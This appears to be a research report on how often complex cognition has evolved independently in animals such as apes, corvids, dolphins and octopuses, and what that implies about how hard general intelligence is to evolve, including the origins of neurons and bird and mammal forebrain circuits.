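# How hard is it for general intelligence to evolve? The evidence from animal minds

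## What does the argument from animal minds claim?

The argument from animal minds uses how often something like intelligence has evolved on Earth to judge how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Apes, crows, parrots, dolphins, elephants and octopuses all learn flexibly and solve problems, and several of them use tools. Their lineages split so long ago that they probably did not inherit these abilities from a common ancestor. This suggests that intelligence evolves easily, but the fact that only one species has built a technological civilisation suggests the opposite.

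Crows and parrots last shared an ancestor with primates more than 300 million years ago, according to *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, yet they perform comparably to primates on many cognitive tasks. Some jays plan for the future, and New Caledonian crows make tools. Humans and octopuses diverged even earlier. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, date their last common ancestor to at least 560 million years ago and describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system.

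How one reconciles the two facts affects estimates of how many inhabited planets have a civilisation. It also affects forecasts of artificial intelligence. Writers such as David Chalmers and Hans Moravec have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. That inference is much weaker if evolution needed extraordinary luck.

### Which intelligence?

The argument could be about the evolution of three different things. Complex cognition means flexible learning, problem solving, tool use or social reasoning at about the level of apes, crows or dolphins. Human-level intelligence means cognition sufficient for open-ended cumulative culture, which is socially learned knowledge that improves over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Technological intelligence means a species that has built a civilisation, which human-level intelligence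 need not lead to.

Complex cognition appears to have evolved several times on Earth, which suggests that evolution produces it without much luck, at least once animals with nervous systems exist. Technological intelligence has evolved only once, so we can infer far less about how hard it is to evolve. Human-level intelligence is harder to count, because Neanderthals and other extinct humans may or may not have had it.

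The step from a human mind to a technological civilisation is not trivial either. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), the two scientists disagreed about how much it matters. Mayr, a Harvard evolutionary biologist, dated the modern human cortex to about 300,000 years ago and counted at least 20 civilisations in the last 10,000 years, only one of which learned to send signals into space. On those figures, people with modern brains lived without civilisation for roughly 97 per cent of their history. Sagan, a Cornell astronomer, thought we could conclude very little from the fact that only one civilisation had built radios, because Europeans had destroyed the Aztecs before anyone could find out whether they would have built radio telescopes in a few more centuries or millennia.

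### What "hard" means

One measure of how hard it is for general intelligence to evolve is the chance that it does so on a planet that already has life. Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes. Under what they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements runs from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. In either case, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. A later section discusses this complication.

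The other measure is the expected waiting time, set against the period for which a planet stays habitable. A simple formula connects the two measures if the change has the same chance of happening in every year. With T for the habitable period and τ for the expected wait, the chance that the change happens in time is

P = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

Shulman and Bostrom's figures give a T of about 5.5 billion years for the Earth. A change with an expected wait of 1 billion years happens on more than 99 per cent of planets with this T, one with a wait of 55 billion years on a little under 10 per cent, and one with a wait of 5.5 trillion years on about one in a thousand. A necessary change whose expected wait exceeds T is called a "hard step". A hard step can still be more likely than not, because a change whose expected wait equals T happens on 63 per cent of planets.

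Estimates that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve usually multiply the probabilities of several necessary steps. Longrich (2019), in *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life*, supposes that seven innovations are necessary: the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, complex animals, skeletons and intelligence. If each has a 10 per cent chance, all seven occur on one planet in 10 million. If each has a 1 per cent chance, they all occur on one in 100 trillion. The percentages are illustrative, not measured. Because the first step is the origin of life, the combined odds are per habitable planet, not per planet with life.

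An innovation can take a long time to evolve and still be likely. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, distinguish several ways that innovations arise. On a "critical path", the preconditions take a long but fairly predictable time to develop, and the innovation then follows reliably. Oxygen may have been such a precondition for animals, and Bains and Schulze-Makuch find it hard to see how it could fill the atmosphere in less than a billion years. In a "random walk", the timing is a matter of chance and the innovation is unlikely to evolve again. In the "many paths" model, many different combinations of chance events can produce the same function, so it evolves sooner or later, by a different mechanism each time. Longrich argues that such useful innovations must be exceedingly improbable because they took so long, which is a fair inference for a random walk but not for a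 critical path.

### Convergence and the eye

Dates alone can't distinguish these cases, so much of the argument rests on convergent evolution, the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. The usual example is the camera eye, which both vertebrates and octopuses have. Conway Morris (2022) notes in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* that their common ancestor had at most a simple eye-spot, so each lineage must have evolved camera eyes separately. Even the position of the retina differs between the two.

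Repetition of this kind is evidence about probability in the way that a run of heads is evidence about a coin. Bains and Schulze-Makuch count at least ten origins of imaging vision and conclude that it is likely to evolve on any planet with light at the surface and organisms larger than the wavelength of that light. They do not need to know how each eye came about, only that it did. (Mayr spoke of "scores" of origins, but he was counting eyes of every sort.)

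However, Shulman and Bostrom point out that eyes in all these lineages use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, which the common ancestor of all animals with eyes already had. Ten origins of vision are therefore good evidence that eyes evolve easily in animals that have these proteins and genes, but no evidence of how easily the proteins and genes themselves evolved. The same caution applies to the evolution of brains, where it matters more.

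### Three readings of the animal record

In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, Shulman lists three possibilities that remain if octopuses, crows and elephants evolved their abilities separately. The whole path to human-level intelligence may be easy. The path may be easy up to the level of apes or crows and hard after that. Or the hard part may have come earlier, in the brain architecture of a common ancestor, so that all these animals share the benefit. This report calls these possibilities "easy throughout", "late barrier" and "early barrier".

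An obvious problem for the easy-throughout reading is that human-level intelligence did not evolve repeatedly. Richard Dawkins, in an exchange published by Scientific American, accepted that if humanoids were close to inevitable, they should have evolved more than once on Earth. He concluded that they are "fairly improbable", but objected to inferring that they are extremely rare. Defenders of the reading can appeal to pre-emption, in which the first lineage with a trait prevents others from evolving or keeping it. Shulman and Bostrom observe that humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the niche of dominant tool-user, so the first species to reach human-level intelligence would usually have no equals even if that intelligence evolved easily. Bains and Schulze-Makuch call this kind of process "pulling up the ladder". The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij has made the broader point,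 reported in Genetic Literacy Project's *Is intelligent life a ‘once in a universe’ likelihood* (2025), that events on a single branch of the tree of life can have explanations other than improbability. Pre-emption explains why no other species has reached human-level intelligence since humans did, but not why no animal filled the open niche during the long period before them.

The late-barrier reading is the most direct fit to the pattern of many clever animals and one civilisation. It is also close to the view of Mayr, who granted "some intelligence" to ravens, parrots, porpoises and apes but thought the step from that to "high intelligence" was very big. By his dates, the hominid line split from the chimpanzee line about 5 million years ago but acquired its large brain only in the last 6 per cent of that time. He took this as a sign that the change needed a rare combination of circumstances,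 and cited the suggestion that mothers had to stop climbing completely before their arms were free to carry helpless infants whose brains were still growing. Shulman and Bostrom describe another way a late barrier could arise. The cognition of a crow or an octopus may not scale, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess but is useless for other tasks. We cannot work out the size of the barrier from this pattern, because we would expect to see about one success on Earth whether life gets past the barrier on half of all planets with crow-like animals or on one in a billion.

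The early-barrier reading places the difficult step before the lineages separated. Longrich notes that eyes, jaws and legs evolved repeatedly, but all within the Eumetazoa, the animals with symmetrical bodies, mouths, guts, muscles and nervous systems, a group that arose only once. Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility that the difficult step was the nervous system, which they also take to have evolved only once, or some obscure genetic or physiological feature of the wormlike ancestor that later made large brains possible. If the difficult step did come this early, octopuses and crows both inherited its result, so they are not separate tests of how difficult it was.

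An early barrier and a late one could both be real. Longrich believes in both: "There are marsupial wolves and moles, but no marsupial humans." Stated carefully, then, the argument from animal minds is evidence only against great difficulty in the middle of the path, between the first simple nervous systems and brains like those of crows, elephants and dolphins. Even this assumes that these animals' abilities are of the same general kind as the ones our own ancestors had. Other evidence is needed to judge how difficult the earlier and later stages were.

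### Simpson, Mayr, Sagan and Conway Morris

Biologists and astronomers were arguing about this well before anyone connected it with AI. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson began the modern dispute with *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (Simpson 1964), which protested against confident talk of extraterrestrial life. Conway Morris (2003), an opponent, summarises it fairly in *The non-prevalence of humanoids*. Simpson accepted that in so large a universe many planets must have life, however uncommon it is. But he denied that the history of life on Earth is any guide to what happens elsewhere. He argued that this history is a chain of particular causes, and that "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist" (quoted on daviddarling.info). He regarded the search for life elsewhere as a gamble at terrible odds.

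Sagan replied to Simpson that people searching the sky need to find only "the functional equivalent of humans", not humanoids. He meant any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope, whatever its shape or chemistry. Even if each evolutionary route to such a creature is unlikely, the combined probability of all the routes may be substantial. This answers the objection about human anatomy, but it assumes that there are many routes. There is some support for that assumption in the case of complex cognition. According to *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, the cortex of whales and dolphins evolved along very different lines from that of primates, yet their abilities are strikingly similar. But the only known route to a creature that can build radio telescopes is the one that led to humans.

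Mayr argued that of the perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one achieved the intelligence needed for a civilisation, whereas eyes evolved many times. He gave two possible reasons. Natural selection may not favour high intelligence, as the millions of species that manage without it suggest, or high intelligence may be extraordinarily difficult to acquire, because brains use a lot of energy. Sagan replied that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", other things being equal, and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. Mayr answered that no bacteria, fungi or plants had become smart, and that among the 28 or more animal phyla only the chordates and, doubtfully, the cephalopods had.

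The figure of one in 50 billion is less damaging to Sagan's case than it looks, because it is a chance per species and the dispute is about the chance per planet. If each species were an independent trial with those odds, a planet that had 50 billion species would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Related species are not independent trials, so this is only a rough guide. Sagan made much the same point without the arithmetic. He argued that if Earth is a fair sample, planets have enormous numbers of species and one of them becomes technological well before the star dies, and that Mayr's ratio is worthless if Earth is not a fair sample. But the 63 per cent is not evidence for Sagan's side, because the ratio comes from Earth, which had to produce a success for anyone to be here to count it. Mayr also ended with a narrower claim than he began with. He said that he was assessing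 the chance of detecting extraterrestrial intelligence with the available means, not whether it could exist.

Conway Morris, a Cambridge evolutionary biologist, drew the opposite conclusion from life on Earth. In the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*, a report on one of his books, he holds that intelligent life will emerge in any habitable zone that neither boils nor freezes, "because intelligence is convergent". He argues that mass extinctions only bring forward by some 50 million years what would have happened anyway, since mammals were already diversifying before the asteroid struck 66 million years ago and would have displaced the dinosaurs without it. He nonetheless thinks that we are alone in the galaxy. According to *No banana-eating snakes or flying donkeys are to be found here*, a Times Higher Education review of his earlier book, he thinks the truly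 improbable step is the origin of life.

More surprisingly, Conway Morris also insists on a "yawning chasm" between human minds and those of apes and crows, and thinks that decades of research have made it look deeper. This weakens his argument. The Cambridge report's signs of convergent intelligence include social playfulness in octopuses and some birds, which is complex cognition at most. If a chasm separates that from human thought, then we can't infer how often human thought evolves from how many lineages have evolved complex cognition.

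## How many times has complex cognition evolved independently?

To count how many times a trait evolved independently, biologists define the trait, mark the living species that have it on the evolutionary tree, work out which ancestors probably had it, and count the branches on which it first appeared. For complex cognition, researchers can disagree at each step, and their choices can change the total several-fold.

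### From a tree to a count

Two species may share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because each evolved it independently (convergent evolution). O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann (2018) explain in *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* that biologists need an accurate evolutionary tree to tell these cases apart, and do not yet have one for cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). The modern groups diversified rapidly more than 100 million years ago and their soft bodies left few fossils, so different genetic datasets still give slightly different trees. It is therefore hard to say whether the abilities of octopuses and cuttlefish evolved once or twice.

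To reconstruct ancestors, biologists usually prefer the history with the fewest changes, a rule called parsimony. Suppose that two lineages have complex cognition and that k lineages branching off between them do not. Either the trait evolved twice, or it evolved once in the common ancestor and the k lineages each lost it. If a gain has probability p and a loss has probability q, the first history has a probability of roughly p² and the second a probability of roughly p × qᵏ. Two origins are then the better explanation if

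p > qᵏ

Simple parsimony treats gains and losses as equally likely, so it favours two origins whenever a single origin would require more than one loss. This is a problem because we are trying to find out how likely a gain is. If each loss has a probability of 10 per cent and a single origin would require two losses, two origins are the better explanation only if a gain has a probability above 1 per cent. If a single origin would require 20 losses, the threshold falls to one in 10²⁰.

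The count is therefore much more certain for distant relatives than for close ones. Apes and crows are unlikely to have inherited complex cognition from their common ancestor, because most other mammals, reptiles and birds would then have to have lost it. Fossils also suggest that primates, whales and elephants did not inherit their abilities from one clever ancestor. Mussini, in *Children of time*, reports that early fossil relatives of all three groups had small brains for their body size.

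The total also depends on how the trait is defined. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, name three groups that independently evolved complex, centralised brains: chordates (which include all vertebrates), cephalopods and arthropods. Apes, dolphins and crows count as one origin if the trait is a centralised brain, but as several if it is complex cognition, because most vertebrates lack complex cognition.

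A stricter definition reduces the total further. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys account for 96 per cent of recorded tool use in primates. Counting only frequent tool users therefore excludes baboons and macaques, and only humans qualify if the definition requires open-ended cumulative culture.

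### The candidate lineages

Discussions of complex cognition regularly include eight lineages. The dates below for primates and birds come from *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*. The date for whales comes from *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, the approximate date for elephants from Mussini, and the date for cephalopods from Shulman and Bostrom.

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | Examples of the behavioural evidence |
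|---|---|---|
| Great apes | 6 to 12 million years ago | Physical problem solving, tool use |
| Baboons and macaques | About 25 million years ago | Innovation, social learning |
| Capuchins | About 35 million years ago | Cracking nuts with tools |
| Toothed whales | More than 95 million years ago | Imitation, mirror self-recognition |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Social learning, mirror self-recognition |
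| Corvids (the crow family) | About 300 million years ago | Tracking hidden objects, making tools |
| Parrots | About 300 million years ago | Tracking hidden objects, abstract concepts |
| Cephalopods | At least 560 million years ago | Memory for what, where and when |

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes how Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and human children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees, whose average age was 10, performed very similarly on problems about the physical world. On social problems, the children did much better than both species of ape. This places chimpanzees well within complex cognition, but our ancestors belonged to the same lineage, so chimpanzees do not count as an origin separate from ours.

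Baboons can pass on and improve behaviour under controlled conditions. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014) had baboons reproduce patterns on touch screens, and used each animal's output as the target for the next in a chain. Performance improved along the chains, the patterns became more structured, and different chains developed different structures. The experimenters set up the transmission, so the results don't show whether baboons do this in the wild.

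Dolphins can imitate both actions and sounds. Researchers in Honolulu placed two bottlenose dolphins side by side, with a partition that let them see each other but not each other's trainers. One dolphin performed an action that it or its trainer had chosen. The other dolphin's trainer then signalled it to copy that action or to do something else. The dolphins copied both familiar and new actions. In a separate experiment, a dolphin imitated nine electronically generated sounds, shifting two of them by exactly an octave. Two dolphins have also passed the mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to inspect a mark on its own body.

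These results were part of a reply to the neuroscientist Paul Manger, who had argued that neither the neurons nor the behaviour of whales and dolphins is evidence of complex cognition. The imitation experiments are hard to reconcile with his claim about behaviour, although they tested very few animals, all of one species.

Elephants have also passed the mirror test, but the rest of the evidence is more tentative. Mussini notes that wild elephants make only one kind of tool, a branch for swatting flies, although captive elephants use a range of unfamiliar tools and may solve some physical problems by insight. Elephants also have an exceptionally strong memory for social information. There is a good case for including them on the list, but it depends more on memory and social life than the case for apes or crows does.

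Researchers have used the same standard scale to test corvids, parrots and apes on object permanence, the recognition that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The scale has 15 tasks of increasing difficulty. In one of the harder tasks, the experimenter puts an object under a small cup, moves the cup behind a screen and secretly leaves the object there. The animal passes if it searches behind the screen, either immediately or after checking the cup. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026) report in *Development of cognition in corvids* that some great apes, parrots and corvids have all reached the highest stage. The studies of young corvids that they compare had small samples, with between 5 and 19 birds of each species.

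Complex cognition probably evolved separately in corvids and parrots. Their last common ancestor lived roughly 96 million years ago, and crows are songbirds, so a single origin would mean that most other songbirds had lost the abilities that crows and parrots kept.

In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, researchers trained cuttlefish to find two kinds of prey in two different places. The less preferred prey became available again after one hour, and the preferred prey after three. To choose well, a cuttlefish had to keep track of what it had eaten, where, and how long ago, and old cuttlefish could still do this. Scrub jays, which are corvids, use the same three kinds of information when they recover stored food. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, see the findings in corvids and in cephalopods such as cuttlefish as a sign that this kind of memory evolved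 outside primates too, but leave open whether similar pressures produced it in each group.

### Four origins within the primates

Most of these studies test one or a few species at a time. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food). They added reports of tactical deception from an existing compilation. Because well-studied species produce more reports, the researchers corrected each species' scores for the number of articles about it.

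They then used principal component analysis to look for a single dimension along which the five correlated measures vary. One dimension accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, and all five measures correlated strongly with it, from 0.74 for tactical deception to 0.88 for tool use. Reader and colleagues interpret this dimension as general intelligence, measured across species instead of across individuals.

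High scores appeared in four places on the primate tree: apes, baboons, macaques and capuchins. Apes averaged 1.55, while the other main groups averaged between −0.48 and −0.02. Lemurs and their relatives did not score significantly lower than monkeys. Primates therefore do not seem to get steadily cleverer the more closely they are related to humans.

Observers may report more clever behaviour in animals they already think are clever. Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis without the great apes and got equivalent results. Across 18 groups of primates, their scores also accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in a separate measure of laboratory performance, or 23 per cent after a correction for evolutionary relatedness. This is reasonable evidence that the scores measure something real, though most of the variation in laboratory performance remains unexplained.

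The count of four is less secure than the measure itself. Reader and colleagues chose it because it needs fewer evolutionary changes than the alternatives, such as a single origin in the common ancestor of apes and Old World monkeys followed by repeated losses. But macaques and baboons are close relatives, and a single origin for both would require perhaps two losses, one in the mandrills and mangabeys and one in the geladas, which are not among the high scorers. By the inequality above, a single origin is the better explanation for these two if losses are fairly common and gains are rare. The separate origin in capuchins is more secure, because if they shared an origin with the Old World primates, many more lineages would have had to lose the trait.

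It is also not settled whether "general intelligence" is the right name for what these species share. Within a species, the usual evidence for a general factor is that individuals who do well on one kind of test also do well on others. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) found this pattern in cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, whose performance correlated across 11 tasks. But Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence* reports a study that retested 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans over 18 months and found no correlation between different social tests. This suggests that an ape's social skills are less unified than a person's, but it does not overturn the comparison across species, because species can differ in overall ability even if individuals within a species do not.

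### Does similar behaviour mean similar cognition?

If a crow and an ape pass the same test, it does not follow that the same mental process evolved in both. Barton and Barrett think comparative psychologists make this inference far too readily. They argue that the field treats cognition as the manipulation of internal representations, which stand in for absent things, and treats eyes, hands and wings as mere channels for input and output. On that view, much the same mental process could evolve in very different bodies. They deny that cognition can be separated from the body in this way.

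One of their examples is the A-not-B task, a widely used test in which a subject first learns that a reward is always in one place, and then watches someone move it to another. Searching in the old place counts as an error. Psychologists have taken it as a test of whether infants have a stable idea of the object. Yet an infant who fails can pass if experimenters attach weights to its arms during part of the test, or stand it up instead of sitting it down. These changes should make no difference if the task measured only the infant's idea of the object.

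MacLean and colleagues used the same task and a second one to compare self-control in 567 animals of 36 species. In the second task, an animal had to reach around the side of a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing directly at the food inside. According to *The comparative science of "self-control"*, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, but the results give little insight into how self-control evolved. Barton and Barrett cite work by Jelbert and colleagues in which training to track hands improved performance on the A-not-B task. A species may therefore fail that task because it does not follow human hands closely, rather than because it lacks self-control.

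Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of monkey and found that an animal's ability to predict the outcome depended on how opposable its own thumbs were. An animal that cannot make a movement may not expect it from someone else. If so, anatomy explains part of the apparent difference in reasoning between species.

Octopuses are the most extreme of the candidate lineages. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm still makes complex exploratory movements. Barton and Barrett accept that octopuses behave intelligently, but see no reason to think that the underlying processes resemble ours. They also object that the abilities researchers look for in other animals, such as planning and understanding other minds, come from a list of human abilities. Some authors call crows "feathered apes", which treats apes as the standard for comparison.

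The choice of species adds a further bias. When *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* reviewed delay of gratification, the ability to wait for a better reward, researchers had tested only eight species of corvid and parrot. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that detailed biological information exists for only about 60 of the roughly 800 species of cephalopod. Researchers tend to pick animals that already seem clever. This raises the count of independent origins by encouraging generous interpretations of those animals, but it also lowers the count because nobody has looked for complex cognition in most other lineages.

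Both errors can occur with fish. Psychologists have treated success with mirrors as a sign of advanced cognition in apes, dolphins and elephants, but some fish species can also use a mirror to guide actions towards their own bodies. Either fish belong on the list of lineages with complex cognition, or the mirror test is weaker evidence for the other lineages than it seemed.

Despite these objections, Barton and Barrett accept that behaviour converges, and this report defines complex cognition by what animals can do. Two species can both count as flexible problem solvers even if their brains solve the problems differently, just as birds and bats both fly. Convergent behaviour is therefore enough to support the count if the question is how easily evolution produces animals that solve unfamiliar problems.

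There is also some evidence that these abilities are not closely tied to particular bodies. In the Honolulu experiments, dolphins copied both humans and other dolphins, and one dolphin, having no legs, used its tail to copy a human's leg movements. However, dolphins often swim in close synchrony, so their talent for imitation may have evolved from a specialised way of moving.

Reader and colleagues found that tool use, deception and social learning are correlated across species. We would have little reason to expect this if evolution had produced a separate specialisation for each problem. But they acknowledge that larger brains may improve vision or movement in ways that help with many tasks at once, an explanation that Barton and Barrett could accept. The correlations are therefore evidence against a mind made of wholly independent parts, but they do not show that there is a form of reasoning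 separate from perception and action.

Similar behaviour is not enough to show that crows or octopuses were on a route that could have led to human-level intelligence. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, such abilities may not scale. Barton and Barrett's objections also apply fully here. None of the experiments above tests how far an animal's abilities could be extended.

### Convergence on minds and convergence on culture

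The philosopher Russell Powell similarly distinguishes the evolution of minds from the evolution of cumulative culture. He has defended the view that complex minds are convergent, and Barton and Barrett cite a paper he wrote with three colleagues as an example of the position they oppose. But he does not think this convergence makes a technological species likely. In a passage that Mussini quotes, he is pessimistic about cumulative culture even on living worlds that "evolve complex brains, sociality, and intelligence broadly conceived".

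Mussini replies that cumulative culture depends on several simpler traits: general intelligence, social life, tool use, and behaviour that animals learn from one another. These have evolved repeatedly and often together. He dates all the known cases to roughly the last 100 million years and argues that the chance of a species with cumulative culture evolving has been rising as life has diversified.

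This shows that the ingredients are not rare, but not how likely they are to combine into cumulative culture. Several lineages have had all four ingredients without developing cumulative culture, so Powell can accept everything Mussini says about them. A large number of clever lineages is even slight evidence against the optimist's view, because each had some opportunity to go further.

### From three origins to nine

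Complex cognition has plausibly evolved independently three to nine times. The low estimate counts primates, toothed whales and birds as one origin each. This assumes that the species with complex cognition in each group inherited it from a shared ancestor, and that many of that ancestor's other descendants lost it. The low estimate also excludes elephants, because the evidence for them is more tentative, and cephalopods, because their behaviour may not reach the level of apes, crows or dolphins.

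The high count of nine includes all four origins within primates, plus one each for toothed whales, elephants, corvids, parrots and cephalopods. It depends on the assumptions that gains of complex cognition are not much rarer than losses, that published reports are a fair guide to ability, and that similar behaviour is enough to classify an animal as having complex cognition. Even nine could be too low if octopuses and cuttlefish evolved their abilities separately, or if complex cognition exists in animals that nobody has tested properly.

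Complex cognition has probably evolved independently five or six times. Primates, toothed whales, elephants, corvids and parrots are so distantly related that separate origins are much more plausible than a single origin followed by many losses. Cephalopods are a sixth case if their behaviour meets the standard. Counts of separate origins among closely related primates depend too heavily on prior beliefs about how hard complex cognition is to evolve.

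One origin in each of these totals lies in our own ancestry, so the independent evidence comes from the remaining two to eight.

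## How independent were the separate origins?

The two to eight origins of complex cognition outside our own ancestry are good evidence only if they were independent of it. On the early-barrier reading they were not independent, because all the clever lineages inherited the same improbable innovation. Let s be the fraction of planets with life on which that innovation evolves, and r the probability that a lineage with it goes on to evolve complex cognition. The number of clever lineages on Earth is evidence about r but not about s, because the innovation must have evolved on any planet with observers. Those observers would be as likely to find six origins if s were one in a billion as if it were one half.

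Eyes in distant lineages share opsins and the PAX6 gene. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory activated the mouse version of PAX6 in parts of fruit-fly larvae that don't normally form eyes, and faceted fly eyes grew there. The same inherited gene therefore starts the growth of two very different kinds of eye. This is an example of deep homology, in which structures that evolved separately depend on shared, inherited genes.

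The lineages also evolved on the same planet. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the Earth's geology or the layout of the Solar System could be unusually favourable to intelligence, which would help every lineage at once. Clever animals may also select for cleverness in their prey and competitors, in which case one origin makes the next more likely. But how much we can learn from a pair of lineages depends mostly on what their last common ancestor already had.

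### Did neurons evolve once or twice?

Comb jellies, which are transparent marine predators, are the main reason to doubt that nervous systems evolved only once. In 2014 the neurobiologist Leonid Moroz and his colleagues reported that the genome of one species lacks many of the genes that neurons use in other animals. Comb jellies also seem to lack several common chemical messengers, including serotonin and dopamine. Moroz concluded that their neurons evolved separately from ours.

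Two later findings made the idea more plausible. In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared which genes sit on the same chromosomes in different animals, and found groupings that sponges share with most other animals but not with comb jellies. This suggests that comb jellies branched off first, before sponges, which have no neurons. Also in 2023, Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that neurons in one nerve net of a young comb jelly fuse into a continuous membrane, whereas most animals' neurons are separate cells that communicate across small gaps.

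Critics reply that sponges may have lost neurons that the first animals had, and that comb jellies may have lost the missing genes. Some analyses of gene sequences still place sponges on the first branch. If comb jellies branched off first, a single origin of neurons requires two losses, one in sponges and one in placozoans, which are tiny flat animals that also lack neurons. Two origins are then the better explanation only if p > q², by the inequality in the previous section. If sponges branched off first, a single origin requires only one loss, and the condition becomes p > q. Neurons are complex, and animals that sit still and filter water may not need them, so losses are plausibly much more likely than gains. The evidence for two origins is respectable but far from conclusive.

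Even if neurons evolved twice, that would not show that everything about them is easy to evolve. The single-celled relatives of animals already have many of the ion channels and proteins that neurons use to send signals, so both kinds of neuron would share a deep homology, as eyes do. No comb jelly has evolved a complex brain, so we don't know whether its kind of nervous system could support one.

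### The worm-like ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses certainly had neurons, but it is less clear whether it had a central nervous system. In 2007 Detlev Arendt's group found that several genes are active in the same side-to-side order in the nerve cord of a marine worm as in the developing spinal cord of vertebrates, which suggests that worms and vertebrates both inherited a cord from this ancestor. In 2018 José María Martín-Durán and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a wider range of worms and other invertebrates. The arrangement of the genes often did not match that of the nerve cords, and they concluded that cords had evolved several times.

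If they are right, vertebrates and octopuses each evolved a central nervous system from something like a diffuse net. If Arendt is right, they inherited a simple nerve cord and evolved only the large brains separately. Either way, their common ancestor had little or no brain. Shulman and Bostrom note that it was also an ancestor of earthworms and nematodes, so whatever it passed on was not sufficient for complex cognition. That inheritance may still have been necessary for complex cognition and unlikely to evolve.

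### The forebrain of birds and mammals

Birds and mammals had much more in common from the start. Their last common ancestor lived around 320 million years ago and already had a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Part of the pallium became the layered neocortex in mammals, while most of it consists of clusters of neurons in birds.

Despite this difference, both groups process sensory information with a similar circuit of three types of neuron. Input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, and pass them to integrator neurons. These pass them to output neurons, which send the result out of the pallium. According to *Conscious birds*, imaging with polarised light has also revealed layers and columns in the bird pallium, though only in its sensory areas.

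Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited this circuit from a common ancestor. One hypothesis is that the output neurons of birds are the same cell type as those in the deep layers of the neocortex, because they connect to similar targets. In *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues*, Fujita, Aoki and colleagues (2019) examined genes specific to those layers and found that the chick versions were active in divergent patterns.

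The most thorough test is by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. They reasoned that an inherited circuit should develop the same way in birds and mammals. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that dividing cells take up, and later checked where the marked neurons had settled. In the chick's main visual circuit, the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form nearby do not join the circuit. In the mouse, other neurons form before the input neurons, and the integrators form last.

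The two circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. The part that produces the chick's visual circuit produces mainly the amygdala and smell-related cortex in mammals. Birds have a second sensory circuit that grows from the same part as the neocortex, but a neuron's role in that circuit does not depend on when it forms.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then compared gene activity in about 3,100 early-forming neurons from chicks and 3,600 from mice. They pooled equal numbers from the two species and used software to group similar cells. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which pass signals along the circuit, came almost entirely from one species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which dampen other neurons' activity, did.

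Other researchers using different methods got similar results. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* draws on cell atlases from chickens, mice and reptiles, and reports that birds share most of their inhibitory cell types with the other groups. Excitatory types are conserved in the hippocampus but have diverged elsewhere in the pallium. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each cell type. They report that this control is highly similar in birds and mammals for inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells.

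Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately, but accept that they cannot rule out that the common ancestor had the circuit and its development later changed while its function stayed the same. They consider this less likely, partly because nobody has found such a circuit in amphibians. But they assume that inherited circuits keep developing in the same way, and they rely on a disputed map of the embryonic pallium. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a long-standing debate about how many divisions the pallium has and how they correspond between species.

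Their gecko results add a further complication. One gecko circuit forms in the same order as the bird's visual circuit, while the other forms its output neurons first, as the mouse's circuit does. Geckos and mice could have inherited this similarity from their common ancestor. The sample was only two or three embryos at each stage, too few for a statistical test.

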